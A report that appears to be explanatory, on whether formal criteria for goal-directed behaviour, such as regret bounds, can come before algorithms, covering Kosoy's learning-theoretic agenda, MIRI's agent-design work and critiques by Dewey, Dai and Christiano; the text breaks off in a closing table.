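# Can goal-directed behaviour be formally specified before the algorithms that achieve it are known?

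## What it means to specify a criterion before an algorithm

Agent foundations is a small field between mathematics, philosophy and computer science. It studies rational agency, which means choosing actions well in pursuit of a goal, given what the chooser can know and compute. Researchers disagree about the order of work. Some want to start by writing down what a rational agent would do, and expect a clear statement to suggest algorithms that people can analyse. Others doubt that this kind of research will produce clearer formal targets, and hold that which theorems anyone can prove depends on the algorithms already available.

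In this report, a criterion is a formal condition that a system's behaviour either meets or fails, stated without saying how the system works. An algorithm is a definite procedure a computer can carry out. Desiderata, the properties somebody wants an agent to have, fall between everyday wishes and criteria, and a desideratum becomes a criterion when somebody formalises it. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes "desiderata-first" from "algorithms-first" research. Desiderata-first researchers look for properties that would make an AI system safe and then for algorithms that provably have them, while algorithms-first researchers start from a plausible kind of algorithm and work out how to make it safe.

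The dispute centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley that studied idealised agents under the heading "highly reliable agent designs". The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the aim as an architecture that will "reliably and autonomously pursue a set of objectives". Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, was pursuing a different direction, and MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* directed readers to a post on why the two differed and to Jessica Taylor's write-up of the motives for MIRI's. In Taylor's account, "principled" AI is based on theories like Bayesian probability, while "messy" AI is produced by a search such as gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments. MIRI's researchers wanted to develop the principled kind, and Christiano wanted ways to align the messy kind with human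 values. This is close to the question of whether the criterion or the algorithm comes first, but distinct from it, since someone could state a criterion in advance and then train a messy system to meet it. According to the summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, many of his disagreements with MIRI "are messy and haven't been made precise".

### Sorting

Sorting a list is a simple example of a task whose criterion can be stated without an algorithm. Every item must appear in the output exactly as often as in the input, and no item may be greater than the one after it. Someone who has never seen a sorting method can understand this criterion and check any answer against it. Given the list 3, 1, 2, the answer 1, 2, 3 passes, while 1, 3, 2 fails because 3 is greater than 2, and 1, 2 fails because the 3 is missing.

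Many different methods can meet the criterion. The crudest tries every arrangement of the items and stops at the first one that passes. The criterion alone is enough to define this method for any finite list, but the method is extremely slow. Ten items have 3,628,800 arrangements. Twenty have about 2.4 × 10^18, and a machine that checked a billion of them a second would need about 77 years to check them all. Merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and then merges the halves, needs at most 69 comparisons for twenty items. Both methods meet the criterion, which does not favour the faster one.

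### An agent with two arms

In the standard model described in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an agent repeatedly takes an action and its environment responds with an observation and a reward. The agent chooses each action using a policy, a function that gives its action after every possible history of these exchanges. Utility is a number that measures how good a whole history is, in the simplest case the sum of its rewards.

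Suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds with two levers, called arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.6; otherwise they pay nothing. The agent does not know which arm is which. Even in this simple problem, a policy is large. Each round can go four ways, so after ten rounds there are more than a million possible histories, and the policy has an entry for every one. An algorithm is a compact way to compute these entries, and quite different algorithms can compute the same ones.

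Regret is how much less an agent earns than the best policy in a stated comparison class would have earned. If the class consists of the two policies that always pull the same arm, the better one earns 600 on average. An agent that always pulls the worse arm earns 500, so its expected regret is 100. An agent that alternates between the arms earns 550, so its expected regret is 50.

A more sensible agent tries each arm 50 times and then commits to whichever gave more reward. Its 50 pulls of the worse arm add 50 × 0.1 = 5 to its regret. If it then commits to the wrong arm, it loses 0.1 in each of the remaining 900 rounds, or 90 altogether. The chance of that is about 16 percent if a coin toss settles ties, so its expected regret is 5 + 0.16 × 90, or about 19.

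| Policy | Expected earnings in 1,000 rounds | Expected regret | Regret per round in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worse arm | 500 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Alternate | 550 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Try each 50 times, then commit | about 581 | about 19 | about 0.016 |
| Always the better arm | 600 | 0 | 0 |

One criterion is that average regret goes to zero. If R(T) is the expected regret after T rounds, then R(T)/T must shrink towards zero as T grows. Anyone can write this down before they know of a single good method, and it already rules out the agent that tries each arm 50 times, which did reasonably well over 1,000 rounds. That agent has a 16 percent chance of choosing the wrong arm however long the game lasts, and it never corrects the mistake. The solution is to make the trial longer for longer games, but to have it grow more slowly than the game does. With a million rounds and 1,000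 tries of each arm, the trial adds 100 to the regret and the chance of choosing wrongly drops to a few in a million, so average regret falls to about 0.0001 per round.

An agent can meet the criterion as just stated by luck. If it always pulls the left arm, and the left arm happens to be the better one, it has no regret. To exclude luck, the condition has to hold whatever rewards the two arms give. The growing trial still meets this stricter condition, but the agent that always pulls the left arm fails it because it has regret whenever the right arm is better.

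Another way to exclude luck is to average over the possibilities. This requires a prior, the probabilities an agent gives to its hypotheses before it has any evidence. Suppose the hypotheses "left is better" and "right is better" each have probability one half. If the agent pulls the right arm and it pays, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "right is better" to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.545. Byrnes explains that regret in this setting is the shortfall against an agent that was certain of the true hypothesis from the start. Averaging this shortfall over the prior gives Bayesian regret. The usual results assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses, which is called realizability. If the arms' chances drift with the time of day, neither hypothesis is true, and more evidence need not lead the agent to anything true.

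A criterion that includes a prior can apply to agents that don't reason with priors. Vanessa Kosoy, the desiderata-first researcher whose programme Byrnes was explaining, makes this point in a reply included in Byrnes's post. She makes no strong claim about what goes on inside the algorithms. She claims that a bound on Bayesian regret is a useful thing to want of them, and says that Q-learning, a method that keeps running estimates of how much each action is worth, certainly satisfies such a bound.

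### Four things that "clearly specified" can mean

A researcher who calls a target clearly specified may mean that it is exact, that it captures what was intended, that something can satisfy it, or that something can satisfy it with practical resources. A target can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others, and much of the argument over criteria and algorithms gets muddled when researchers don't distinguish them.

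The mathematical part of specifying a criterion is making it exact, so that every behaviour either meets it or does not, with no further judgement needed. "Average regret goes to zero, whatever rewards the two arms give" is exact in this sense, while "be helpful" is not.

An exact condition may still miss what its author meant. If a program is required only to produce output in order, one that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. The long-run regret criterion has a similar but less obvious fault. An agent can waste the first billion rounds and still bring its average regret to zero afterwards, so the criterion gives no assurance to someone who has only 1,000 rounds to play. Proof does not settle whether a condition captures what its author meant. People find such faults by thinking of odd cases and noticing that they dislike the result.

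Some conditions are exact and faithful, but nothing can meet them. In the classic example from computing, Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A similar problem arises for agents if we change the game so that one arm pays 1 every time, a single pull of the other ends all payments for ever, and nothing reveals which is which. Whichever arm an agent pulls first, it loses everything in one of the two possible worlds, and tossing a coin loses half on average in both. So no policy brings average regret to zero in both worlds. The fatal arm leads to what Kosoy calls a trap, a state after which regret keeps growing in proportion to time, whatever the agent does next. A theorist who wants a criterion that agents can meet has to exclude traps, give the agent some help with them, or weaken the criterion.

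A useful algorithm must also run with acceptable resources. Computer scientists call a problem tractable when the resources for solving it grow acceptably with its size, usually no faster than some fixed power of it. Sorting a list by trying every arrangement satisfies the sorting criterion but is useless for twenty items. AIXI is an extreme case. It is Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that weighs all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI does reasonably well in all of those environments, under some assumptions, but is uncomputable. Its policy exists as a mathematical object, but no computer can carry it out, even with unlimited time and memory. For agents that computers can run, theorists have proved upper limits on regret (regret bounds) in many settings.

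Distinguishing the four meanings makes some of the disagreement over MIRI's work easier to understand. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, by the head of technical AI safety research at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, describes the ideal result as a full and principled description of a system that reasons and decides in pursuit of some goal, "not taking into account issues of efficiency". The description must be exact and faithful, but efficiency is left for later. One of the writer's doubts, that such descriptions may prove too demanding for any practical system, is about efficiency and could be right even if the description were flawless.

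Demski and Garrabrant worry about a more basic problem. In the two-arm game, it is clear what another policy would have earned, because the agent is separate from the machine and chooses between two levers. An agent that is part of the world it acts on has no such clearly defined options. It has "just an environment", as they put it, and the environment contains the agent, so it is unclear what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. Regret is a comparison with that alternative, so for agents of this kind the difficulty starts with defining regret exactly, before the question of computing it arises.

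### Two subjects under one name

"Goal-directed behaviour" covers two questions: how well an agent pursues a goal that somebody has specified, and whether a system has a goal at all and, if so, which one. Regret addresses the first question by measuring the agent's shortfall in total payment, which is the specified goal.

A criterion that measures how well a system performs may not show whether the system is pursuing a goal. A device jammed so that it always pulls the better arm of a two-armed bandit has zero regret, but nobody would say it is trying to win money. A beginner who loses every game of chess is still trying to win.

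Rohin Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and the board and uses minimax, a search for the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best replies. The other looks up each move in a table. They play identically, so any measure of how well they play must give them the same score. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, but the table program keeps making three in a row. Shah suggests that a system is goal-directed when there is a goal that lets people predict its behaviour in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve that goal.

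This criterion is unfinished and inexact, but it is still a condition on behaviour, provided that "behaviour" includes games the programs have not yet played. Shah wants "human well-being" to count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" not to count, but he admits that he does not know how to draw the line in theory. Defining a goal-directed system as one that maximises the expected value of some utility function does not help, because every system, including the table and the jammed lever, maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever the system in fact does and 0 to everything else. Later work has tried to do better with numerical measures, such as the one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which applies whether or not the utility function is known.

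The two subjects also place different demands on a theory. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) takes up Demski's distinction between building agents from the ground up and predicting roughly what agents will do. A theory for building agents has to make at least one advanced system understandable, and the builders can choose which. A theory for predicting them has to work for any system, including one produced by a training process nobody understands. The paper compares this to the difference between "there exists" and "for all" in logic. A regret criterion could be all a builder needs and still not help someone work out what goal, if any, a finished system has.

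## The case for stating a theory of rational agency first

The case for putting theory first comes mainly from MIRI's researchers and from Vanessa Kosoy. Their reasons differ, but they fit together into one argument:

1. If people could not write a program for a task even with unlimited computing power, they are confused about the task itself.
2. Experiments alone will not remove that confusion for very capable AI, because without a theory nobody knows how far results from one system carry over to another.
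3. Intelligence is a natural concept, and natural concepts have useful mathematical theories.
4. People can say what an intelligent agent achieves while they can still only speculate about how it works inside, so a theory should begin with what it achieves.
5. The best way to state this is an upper limit on regret that an agent can meet with realistic computing resources.
6. Proving that some agent can meet the limit is a good way to find an algorithm that does.

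MIRI makes the claim about unlimited computing power. MIRI and Kosoy both doubt that experiments are enough, and the remaining claims are Kosoy's. She calls the claim about natural concepts a conjecture, and the last claim is more a description of how she works than a position she argues for.

### Chess on an unlimited computer

MIRI's researchers call their method unbounded analysis. The article *Unbounded analysis* defines this as working out how a program would behave if it had more computing power than could physically exist, and uses chess as its main example.

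In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside it. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. Poe had no idea what a chess-playing machine should compute, so a bigger machine would not have helped him. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it had enough time.

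The program uses minimax, which scores a finished game 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins, and then works backwards. If White is to move, a position takes the highest value among the positions one move away, and if Black is to move, it takes the lowest. Every game must end, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw, so minimax gives every position a value. Perfect play means always moving to a position with the best value for the player.

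No computer can carry this out in full. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs give about 10^120. Practical programs look only a few moves ahead, estimate the value of the positions they reach (by counting pieces, for example), and apply the same rule of highest and lowest values to those estimates.

Suppose White has two possible moves. Black's replies to the first lead to positions with estimated values of 0 and 1, and Black's replies to the second lead to −1 and 3. Black will choose the lower value each time, so under the minimax rule White's moves are worth 0 and −1, and White should play the first. Once the program has found the reply worth −1, it can skip the position worth 3, because the second move is already sure to be worse than the first. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. A search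 six moves deep, with 30 choices each time, reaches 729 million positions. If the program happens to examine the moves in the best order, pruning cuts this to about 54,000. Programmers can prove that the answer stays the same because minimax defines the right answer.

Good chess programs still took decades to develop. *Unbounded analysis* counts 47 years from Shannon's paper to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In between, according to *Chess and Informatics*, programs beat club players in the 1960s, reached a master's rating in 1981 and beat a grandmaster in a match in 1988.

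Shannon's work on chess supports only the narrower claim that an exact definition can guide the search for algorithms. The criterion behind minimax is to secure the best result that no opponent can prevent. Minimax itself is already an algorithm, although an impossibly slow one, so a researcher who asks for a program for an unlimited computer is asking for more than a criterion. Shannon described both the perfect method and practical ones in the same paper, and there was never a long period when people had the definition but no algorithm.

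### A goal nobody could program

MIRI's researchers thought AI research was still in Poe's position on some questions. In a 2015 statement of its approach, MIRI asked how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible.

If the goal were a high score from a sealed box that nothing could damage, researchers would know to write a limited version of AIXI, Hutter's model agent. This version would consider only computer programs up to some length as hypotheses about the box and give more weight to the simpler ones. It would not need to look inside a hypothesis, because each hypothesis predicts the score.

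The agent does not observe the amount of diamond in the universe. To pursue it, the agent would have to find carbon atoms and the bonds between them in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even for the Jupiter-sized computer. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, put realistic world-models first among the topics in highly reliable agent design. The others were decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to give probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted) and Vingean reflection (how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict in detail).

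MIRI expects these programs to supply concepts, as probability theory has, and does not expect anyone to run them. The 2015 statement grants that neural network researchers could have got quite far without probability theory. But they would have had no notion of a prior, so they could not have checked for hypotheses with a prior probability of zero, which a system can never learn however much evidence it sees.

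Defenders of unbounded analysis admit that mistakes are easier to miss because nobody can run the code. A simplification can also remove the difficulty being studied. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly to see what it would do. But an agent that simulates another exactly must be larger than it, so each generation would be weaker than the last. The researchers therefore added the requirement that the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. They then tried agents that search for logical proofs about their successors, but could not get even these to work. They took this as a sign of a real gap in their understanding, though *Unbounded analysis* acknowledges that the use of logic may have created part of the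 problem.

### Why Kosoy chose learning theory

Kosoy first described her programme in 2018 and restated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which would let people prove, under stated assumptions, that a particular AI design pursues the goals its designers intended. People would still have to check the assumptions, as they do in cryptography, but she considers this much better than trusting a long series of informal steps. She also expects a theory to help people who never calculate with it, just as the concepts of heat and entropy help engineers think about engines.

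She expects such a theory to exist because she thinks intelligence is a natural concept, unlike, say, the shape of Africa's coastline. She uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to choose in ways that promote one's goals in an environment one does not fully know. She argues that evolution selected people for such things as gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they can design rockets. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, each for its own task.

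A commenter on Kosoy's 2018 statement suggested a third possibility, that intelligence is a large collection of tricks, each of which helps a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. The commenter compared this to the human body, which can do many things without having a simple core. Kosoy found this plausible, but thought that only a few of the tricks would matter for the broad performance limits she wants to prove. The rocket argument is therefore evidence against intelligence being a collection of unrelated tricks, but it does little to show that the theory will be simple.

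Learning theory suits Kosoy's definition because it studies how well an agent can do when it starts without knowing its environment. She holds that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Learning which hypothesis is true therefore means that the agent's average regret goes to zero no matter which hypothesis is true. She calls this a frequentist guarantee, meaning it holds in each world the agent considers, not just on average across them.

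An agent can do as well as possible on average under its own prior and still do badly in the actual world. Suppose an agent thinks there is a fair chance that lifting its left arm will send it to hell. Its best policy under that prior is never to lift the arm, so it never learns that lifting it is harmless. Kosoy thinks a definition of intelligence should explain why intelligent agents succeed in the world they are in. The same commenter objected that evolution tries many priors, so it is no coincidence that animals have good ones. However, the commenter granted that we still need to explain why a simple prior does well in this universe at all.

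Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the prior, connects success on average with success under each hypothesis. An agent's expected regret cannot be negative under any hypothesis. So if there are finitely many hypotheses, each with positive probability, Bayesian regret per round can go to zero only if regret per round goes to zero under every hypothesis. At any given time, though, Bayesian regret limits regret less tightly under unlikely hypotheses. If Bayesian regret is 0.001 per round, regret could still be 0.1 per round under a hypothesis with probability 0.01.

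In her replies to Byrnes, Kosoy makes the stronger claim that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. (Reinforcement learning is learning to act from rewards.) Her reasoning is that people use such an algorithm because it learns to do well in many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in, so a prior spread over those environments should give it vanishing average regret. Without the word "natural", the claim would be trivial, since even a device that always pulls the left arm has no regret under a prior that assigns probability 1 to the left arm being better. Kosoy wants a prior that favours hypotheses with short descriptions, covers a very broad range of them, and allows good regret bounds with feasible computation. Finding one is part of her research programme, so nobody can yet test the claim fully.

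### Why the cost of computing belongs in the theory

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* puts computational limits first among the problems to solve, ahead of traps and the choice of goals. These limits affect both how fast an agent runs and what a criterion can reasonably require of it. An agent can use only hypotheses that it has the resources to compute with. The real world contains the agent and much else, so it is more complicated than any of those hypotheses. Realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, therefore fails. A theorist who ignored computational limits could make that assumption and never face this problem.

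In her 2018 statement, Kosoy nevertheless left the hardest questions about computation until last. She would first ask how much experience an agent needs, regardless of how much computation it uses. Next she would look for "weakly feasible" algorithms, whose running time grows polynomially with the number of hypotheses. This standard is still generous, because about 10^30 hypotheses take 100 bits to describe, and an algorithm that had to examine each of them would never finish. "Strongly feasible" algorithms would take polynomial time even for the full range of hypotheses, but in 2018 theorists had such guarantees only in narrow settings, such as environments with few states. She wanted theorists to consider computation from the beginning, so that they would not pursue criteria with no prospect of a practical algorithm.

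### From a criterion to an algorithm

Posterior sampling, a method Kosoy uses in many of her proofs, shows how a criterion can lead to an algorithm. The criterion might be, for example, that average regret must vanish in every environment the agent considers possible.

The theorist first asks what would make this attainable. It is impossible if one unlucky action can permanently ruin the agent's prospects, as with the fatal arm in the earlier example. One solution is to assume that the environment restarts at regular intervals, called episodes, so that the effects of a mistake never last long.

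Next comes the proof. The agent doesn't know the best policy for the true environment. But suppose that at the start of each episode the agent picks one hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. If the prior is right, then given the evidence so far, the true environment is just as likely to be any particular hypothesis as the agent is to pick it. So the best possible reward is the same on average in the true environment as in the one the agent picked, and

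expected regret in an episode = expected reward according to the hypothesis picked − expected reward in the true environment, both for the policy the agent follows.

The unknown best policy no longer appears. The only remaining term is the error in a prediction about the agent's own policy, which the agent is about to try. If the error is large, the agent learns something from the result. There is a limited amount to learn in a small environment, so the errors shrink and average regret goes to zero. The proof only works if the agent picks hypotheses in this way, and that requirement is enough to specify the algorithm.

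In the game with two arms, each round can count as an episode. The agent begins by pulling either arm with probability one half. If the right arm pays, the agent pulls it next with probability 0.545, the updated figure from the earlier example. Over 1,000 rounds the expected regret is about 7, and it hardly grows afterwards, whereas trying each arm 50 times and then committing to one gave about 19. The comparison slightly favours posterior sampling, because this agent starts knowing that one arm pays with probability 0.5 and the other with 0.6.

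An explicit regret bound also addresses the complaint that an agent could waste a billion rounds and still satisfy a long-run criterion. For an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of τ steps, theorists have shown that the expected regret of posterior sampling after T steps grows no faster than τS√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 400√T, which falls to 0.01 per step only after 1.6 billion steps. Actual regret may be far lower, but the bound does not guarantee that.

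The last stage is to relax the assumptions. *Dimensional regret without resets* drops the restarts but still assumes that there are no traps. It adapts a known bound so that regret depends on measures of how hard the environment is to learn rather than on the number of states and actions. To deal with traps, Kosoy proposed delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent sometimes hands control to a human adviser and learns which actions are safe. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a bound for agents that cannot see their reward directly but can estimate it through experiments, which may be costly. Her later work on infra-Bayesianism weakens realizability, and she wrote her master's thesis on regret in one such setting. These results need assumptions of their own. For instance, delegation needs an adviser who avoids disasters, and it is unclear whether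 any human could do so while an AI system was carrying out plans that the human did not understand.

The derivation shows that a criterion and a proof can be enough to arrive at an algorithm, but in this case people had the algorithm first. William Thompson proposed this kind of sampling for choosing between two treatments in 1933, decades before anyone proved the regret bounds.

### Kosoy and Demski on where to start

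Kosoy defended her approach in a 2019 exchange with Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*. Demski had argued that sufficiently advanced agents would reason in something like a logical way and could learn from computations before they met the situations those computations described. Once such an agent understood the rules of chess, for example, it should be able to improve by thinking, without playing thousands of real games.

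Kosoy replied that Demski was thinking about what happens inside an algorithm, while she asks what desiderata the algorithm satisfies. She trusts her approach more because people can only speculate about how intelligent agents work, but should be able to explain what an intelligent agent is. She pointed out that regret bounds do not mention prediction, yet posterior sampling makes predictions, and the proof of its regret bound shows why they help. She had seen no comparable argument that logic helps an agent get more reward. She wanted any advantages of reasoning ahead to be stated as desiderata before anyone used them to justify ad hoc algorithms built on logic.

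Demski answered that he works from desiderata too. He thinks that a single game between two agents that can read each other's source code is somewhat like a repeated game, and he wants a criterion of rationality that captures this. He suggested that Kosoy starts with a fairly fixed notion of regret and looks for ways to achieve it, while he is looking for the notion of regret that captures what he is trying to understand. Kosoy disagreed, saying that she does both and that refining the regret criterion is an important part of the work.

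Kosoy also tried to put his idea about chess into her own terms. In her example, an agent is attached to a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. Part of its environment behaves like a short program that runs slowly, and a much longer program gives the same results quickly. The agent can learn the short program from a few observations, but running it takes too long to be useful. In its spare time, the agent can work out that the two programs agree, and then use the fast one. A theorist could express the benefit of thinking before acting as a better regret bound for the same resources. Kosoy called the proposal half-baked and had not worked out the details.

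Both want to start from desiderata, but they still disagree about which ones matter and whether logic has any place in them.

### Who pursues the work now

Kosoy remains the programme's central figure. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo introduces her as an independent researcher supported by MIRI, which has turned towards outreach and policy. She has been trying to bring in more people. In February 2025 she asked who would be interested in a mentorship programme on the agenda, and in January 2026 she invited applications to work with her at PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships, according to notices listed in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*. Others have written teaching material, including *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, which explains regret using the example of a bird that chooses between three levers.

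The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also includes learning theory in its Alignment Project. AISI's *Learning Theory* is about how training affects what a system does in new situations, which is closer to studying existing algorithms than to defining rational agency.

Kosoy wrote in 2023 that most of the work remained to be done and that it was hard to say whether a solution would arrive in time. A later commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* admired the mathematics but expected more from programmes that rely on automating research.

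### What the theory-first view predicts

Kosoy has said she would be persuaded that a theory is on the right track if it is rich, connects with other bodies of knowledge, explains things and is useful in practice. These tests are rather loose. The argument for putting theory first also has more specific consequences, although neither she nor MIRI lists them in this form.

| If the view is right | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
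|---|---|---|
| Criteria help people find algorithms | Researchers state a criterion and find a new algorithm while trying to meet it | Algorithms usually come first, and criteria only describe them afterwards |
| Good criteria survive limits on computing | Affordable algorithms meet strong criteria in wider and wider kinds of environment | Each step towards realism makes the criterion impossible, too expensive or too weak to be useful |
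| Successful learning methods have something in common | Methods found by trial and error turn out to have vanishing regret under a broad, simple prior | Each method needs a prior made to fit it |
| The theory applies to real systems | It predicts how existing systems behave in new situations | It covers only agents that nobody builds |

Powerful AI systems that nobody designed from a theory are weaker evidence against the view than they may appear. MIRI already allowed in 2015 that trial and error could take people a long way. The view predicts that builders will struggle to know when such systems are reliable, not that they will be unable to build them.

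Kosoy has also used the theory to describe one way AI might develop. A learning algorithm that works well only when the truth is among its hypotheses might learn to imitate a human mind, since a mind is much simpler than the whole world. It could reach roughly human ability while lacking something that humans have, and progress might level off there until researchers found the missing part. She offered this "imitation plateau" as a possibility, not a forecast. The idea is hard to test because AI companies now combine imitation with reinforcement learning, and progress beyond human ability could come from either.

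## The case that available algorithms decide what can be proved

People who doubt that theory should come first make different claims. Some expect that more research on rational agency will do little to clarify the formal target. Some hold that a useful safety theorem has to be about a procedure people already have or can at least foresee. Some conclude that researchers should start from the algorithms AI developers use now. Someone can accept one claim and reject the others. A mathematician might agree that every guarantee needs a known algorithm and still prefer to invent a new one. Someone else might expect a lot from theory but start from existing algorithms because time is short.

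Wei Dai, an independent researcher known for his work on decision theory, and Daniel Dewey, who wrote the Open Philanthropy assessment of MIRI, give the best reasons to expect little from theory. Byrnes makes the clearest argument about proofs. Christiano, who would start from existing algorithms, gives the best argument for doing so.

### Would more research make the target clearer?

In a comment on Taylor's write-up of the disagreement between MIRI and Christiano, Dai pointed out that people are still confused about how expected utility maximisation applies to bargaining, and about what priors are or ought to be, many decades after those ideas appeared. Writing down a prior for the game with two arms is easy, but it is much harder to say which prior a rational agent should start with when it knows almost nothing about its world.

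Dai also attributed the slow progress to the lack of an easy way to check ideas, such as an experiment or a proof. Without one, people's opinions tend to diverge, as they do in politics and religion. Agent foundations does have proofs, but a proof cannot show that a definition captures what its author meant. Dai's worry therefore applies much more to the choice of definitions than to the mathematics that follows.

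He was writing about philosophical problems in general, especially how people could work out what they really value. He was more pessimistic than MIRI or Christiano, but he didn't ask either to stop. He wanted other people to try approaches that didn't depend on the same assumptions.

In her write-up, Taylor attributes a different reason for doubt to Christiano. Researchers in agent foundations often start with an ideal Bayesian agent that maximises a utility function, then ask what has to change to make the agent realistic. This leads to problems such as decision theory and how an agent can keep the same goal when its picture of the world changes. But there is no clear argument that these problems are part of the one Christiano wants to solve, which is roughly how to build an AI that helps people with what they want in the ordinary sense. People may not have a utility function or a decision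 theory, and an AI might be able to help them without settling what either should be.

Christiano worries that theoretical work could succeed and still clarify the wrong target. This is a more serious problem for the theory-first view than slow progress, which shows only that the work is hard.

Taylor adds that good reasoning may be as messy in its details as biology, which has a few large principles, such as evolution, but no short set of rules. AI researchers have often tried to formalise an idealised version of how people do something, and this has not always produced the most capable systems. The success of deep learning suggests that systems usually learn good rules of reasoning rather than having them programmed in.

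She also presents the opposing argument, and says Nate Soares of MIRI confirmed that it resembled some of his main reasons for the work. People who train a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true may still not know how anyone should assign probabilities to unproved statements. The network only makes their confusion harder to see. Taylor's example of removing such confusion is minimax, an idealised form of planning that people could in principle have discovered by noticing how they think during a game. A program that approximates minimax chooses moves for reasons a person can follow. Without such a description, developers need some other explanation of why their AI does what they want, and MIRI's researchers found it hard to imagine one.

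### Dewey's estimate

Dewey, explaining his doubts in 2017, said that he and others had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for MIRI's work on highly reliable agent designs. None of the attempts captured MIRI's views well or persuaded him, so he settled on a simpler argument. In this argument, advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. If its designers lack a satisfying account of how it should reason and decide, they will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic. They should therefore start by understanding what they are doing. Dewey compared this to basic science, which has an excellent record of finding important truths that nobody could have predicted.

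He accepted much of the argument, including that AIXI and similar models are unsatisfying and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they have no description of it that gives them confidence. But he doubted whether MIRI's research would provide such a description.

He estimated a 20 percent chance, roughly, that the research, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned systems around the time they could first build advanced AI of any kind, assuming relatively little other alignment research took place. After allowing for the alternatives, he lowered the estimate to about 10 percent, which he considered the relevant figure for deciding how much to support the work.

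The drop from 20 to 10 percent reflects Dewey's view that a different approach might do the same job, and is not evidence against the theory itself. In this approach, developers train a system directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. He expected something like this to work, which would leave less for MIRI's research to add. He also said that serious problems with it would make him more optimistic about MIRI's approach. The 20 percent figure is therefore more informative about whether theory can guide the design of AI at all.

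Dewey's main evidence for that figure was the lack of a precedent. He described MIRI's aim as a set of axioms that completely characterise some aspect of reasoning. He had found no case in which such a description had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or design a system that avoided one. AIXI was a particularly strong example because it was very close to the kind of result MIRI wanted but did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. Dewey acknowledged that people might not have tried hard enough, and said he would learn a lot from serious attempts.

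MIRI's researchers can answer that they want only concepts from their idealised programs. Dewey's own account contains a little evidence for this. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought other work in the field might play a similar role, but considered this a much weaker case than the one he understood MIRI to be making. It does seem weaker, because an inspiring idea may help people build capable systems without giving them any reason to trust the result.

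Dewey also considered reviews of five MIRI papers by seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work, although Open Philanthropy called this conclusion especially tentative. Some reviewers found one of the papers novel and impressive. AI researchers had shown more interest in MIRI's work on other topics, such as how to specify human values, so Dewey doubted that MIRI's unusual style and position outside universities could explain the poor reception of this research.

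Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory, partly because a few philosophers who had studied the work closely told him so. Yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He recognised that a lack of supporters can therefore be misleading, and he needed his other evidence to argue that it was not misleading here.

Dewey's assessment is much less damaging to Kosoy's version of the theory-first view. His point about precedents concerned complete descriptions of how an agent reasons, which he compared unfavourably with other kinds of theory. A regret bound limits only one quantity, and theorists have proved such bounds for methods that people can run.

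### Which theorems need an algorithm

The claim that algorithms decide what anyone can prove is too strong as it stands, because some theorems don't depend on having one.

| What the theorem states | Example | What the proof starts from |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure can do this | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop | A definition of "procedure" |
| Some policy does this | The first player can always win at Hex | The rules of the game |
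| This procedure does this | Posterior sampling has vanishing regret in small environments that restart | The procedure, and assumptions about the environment |

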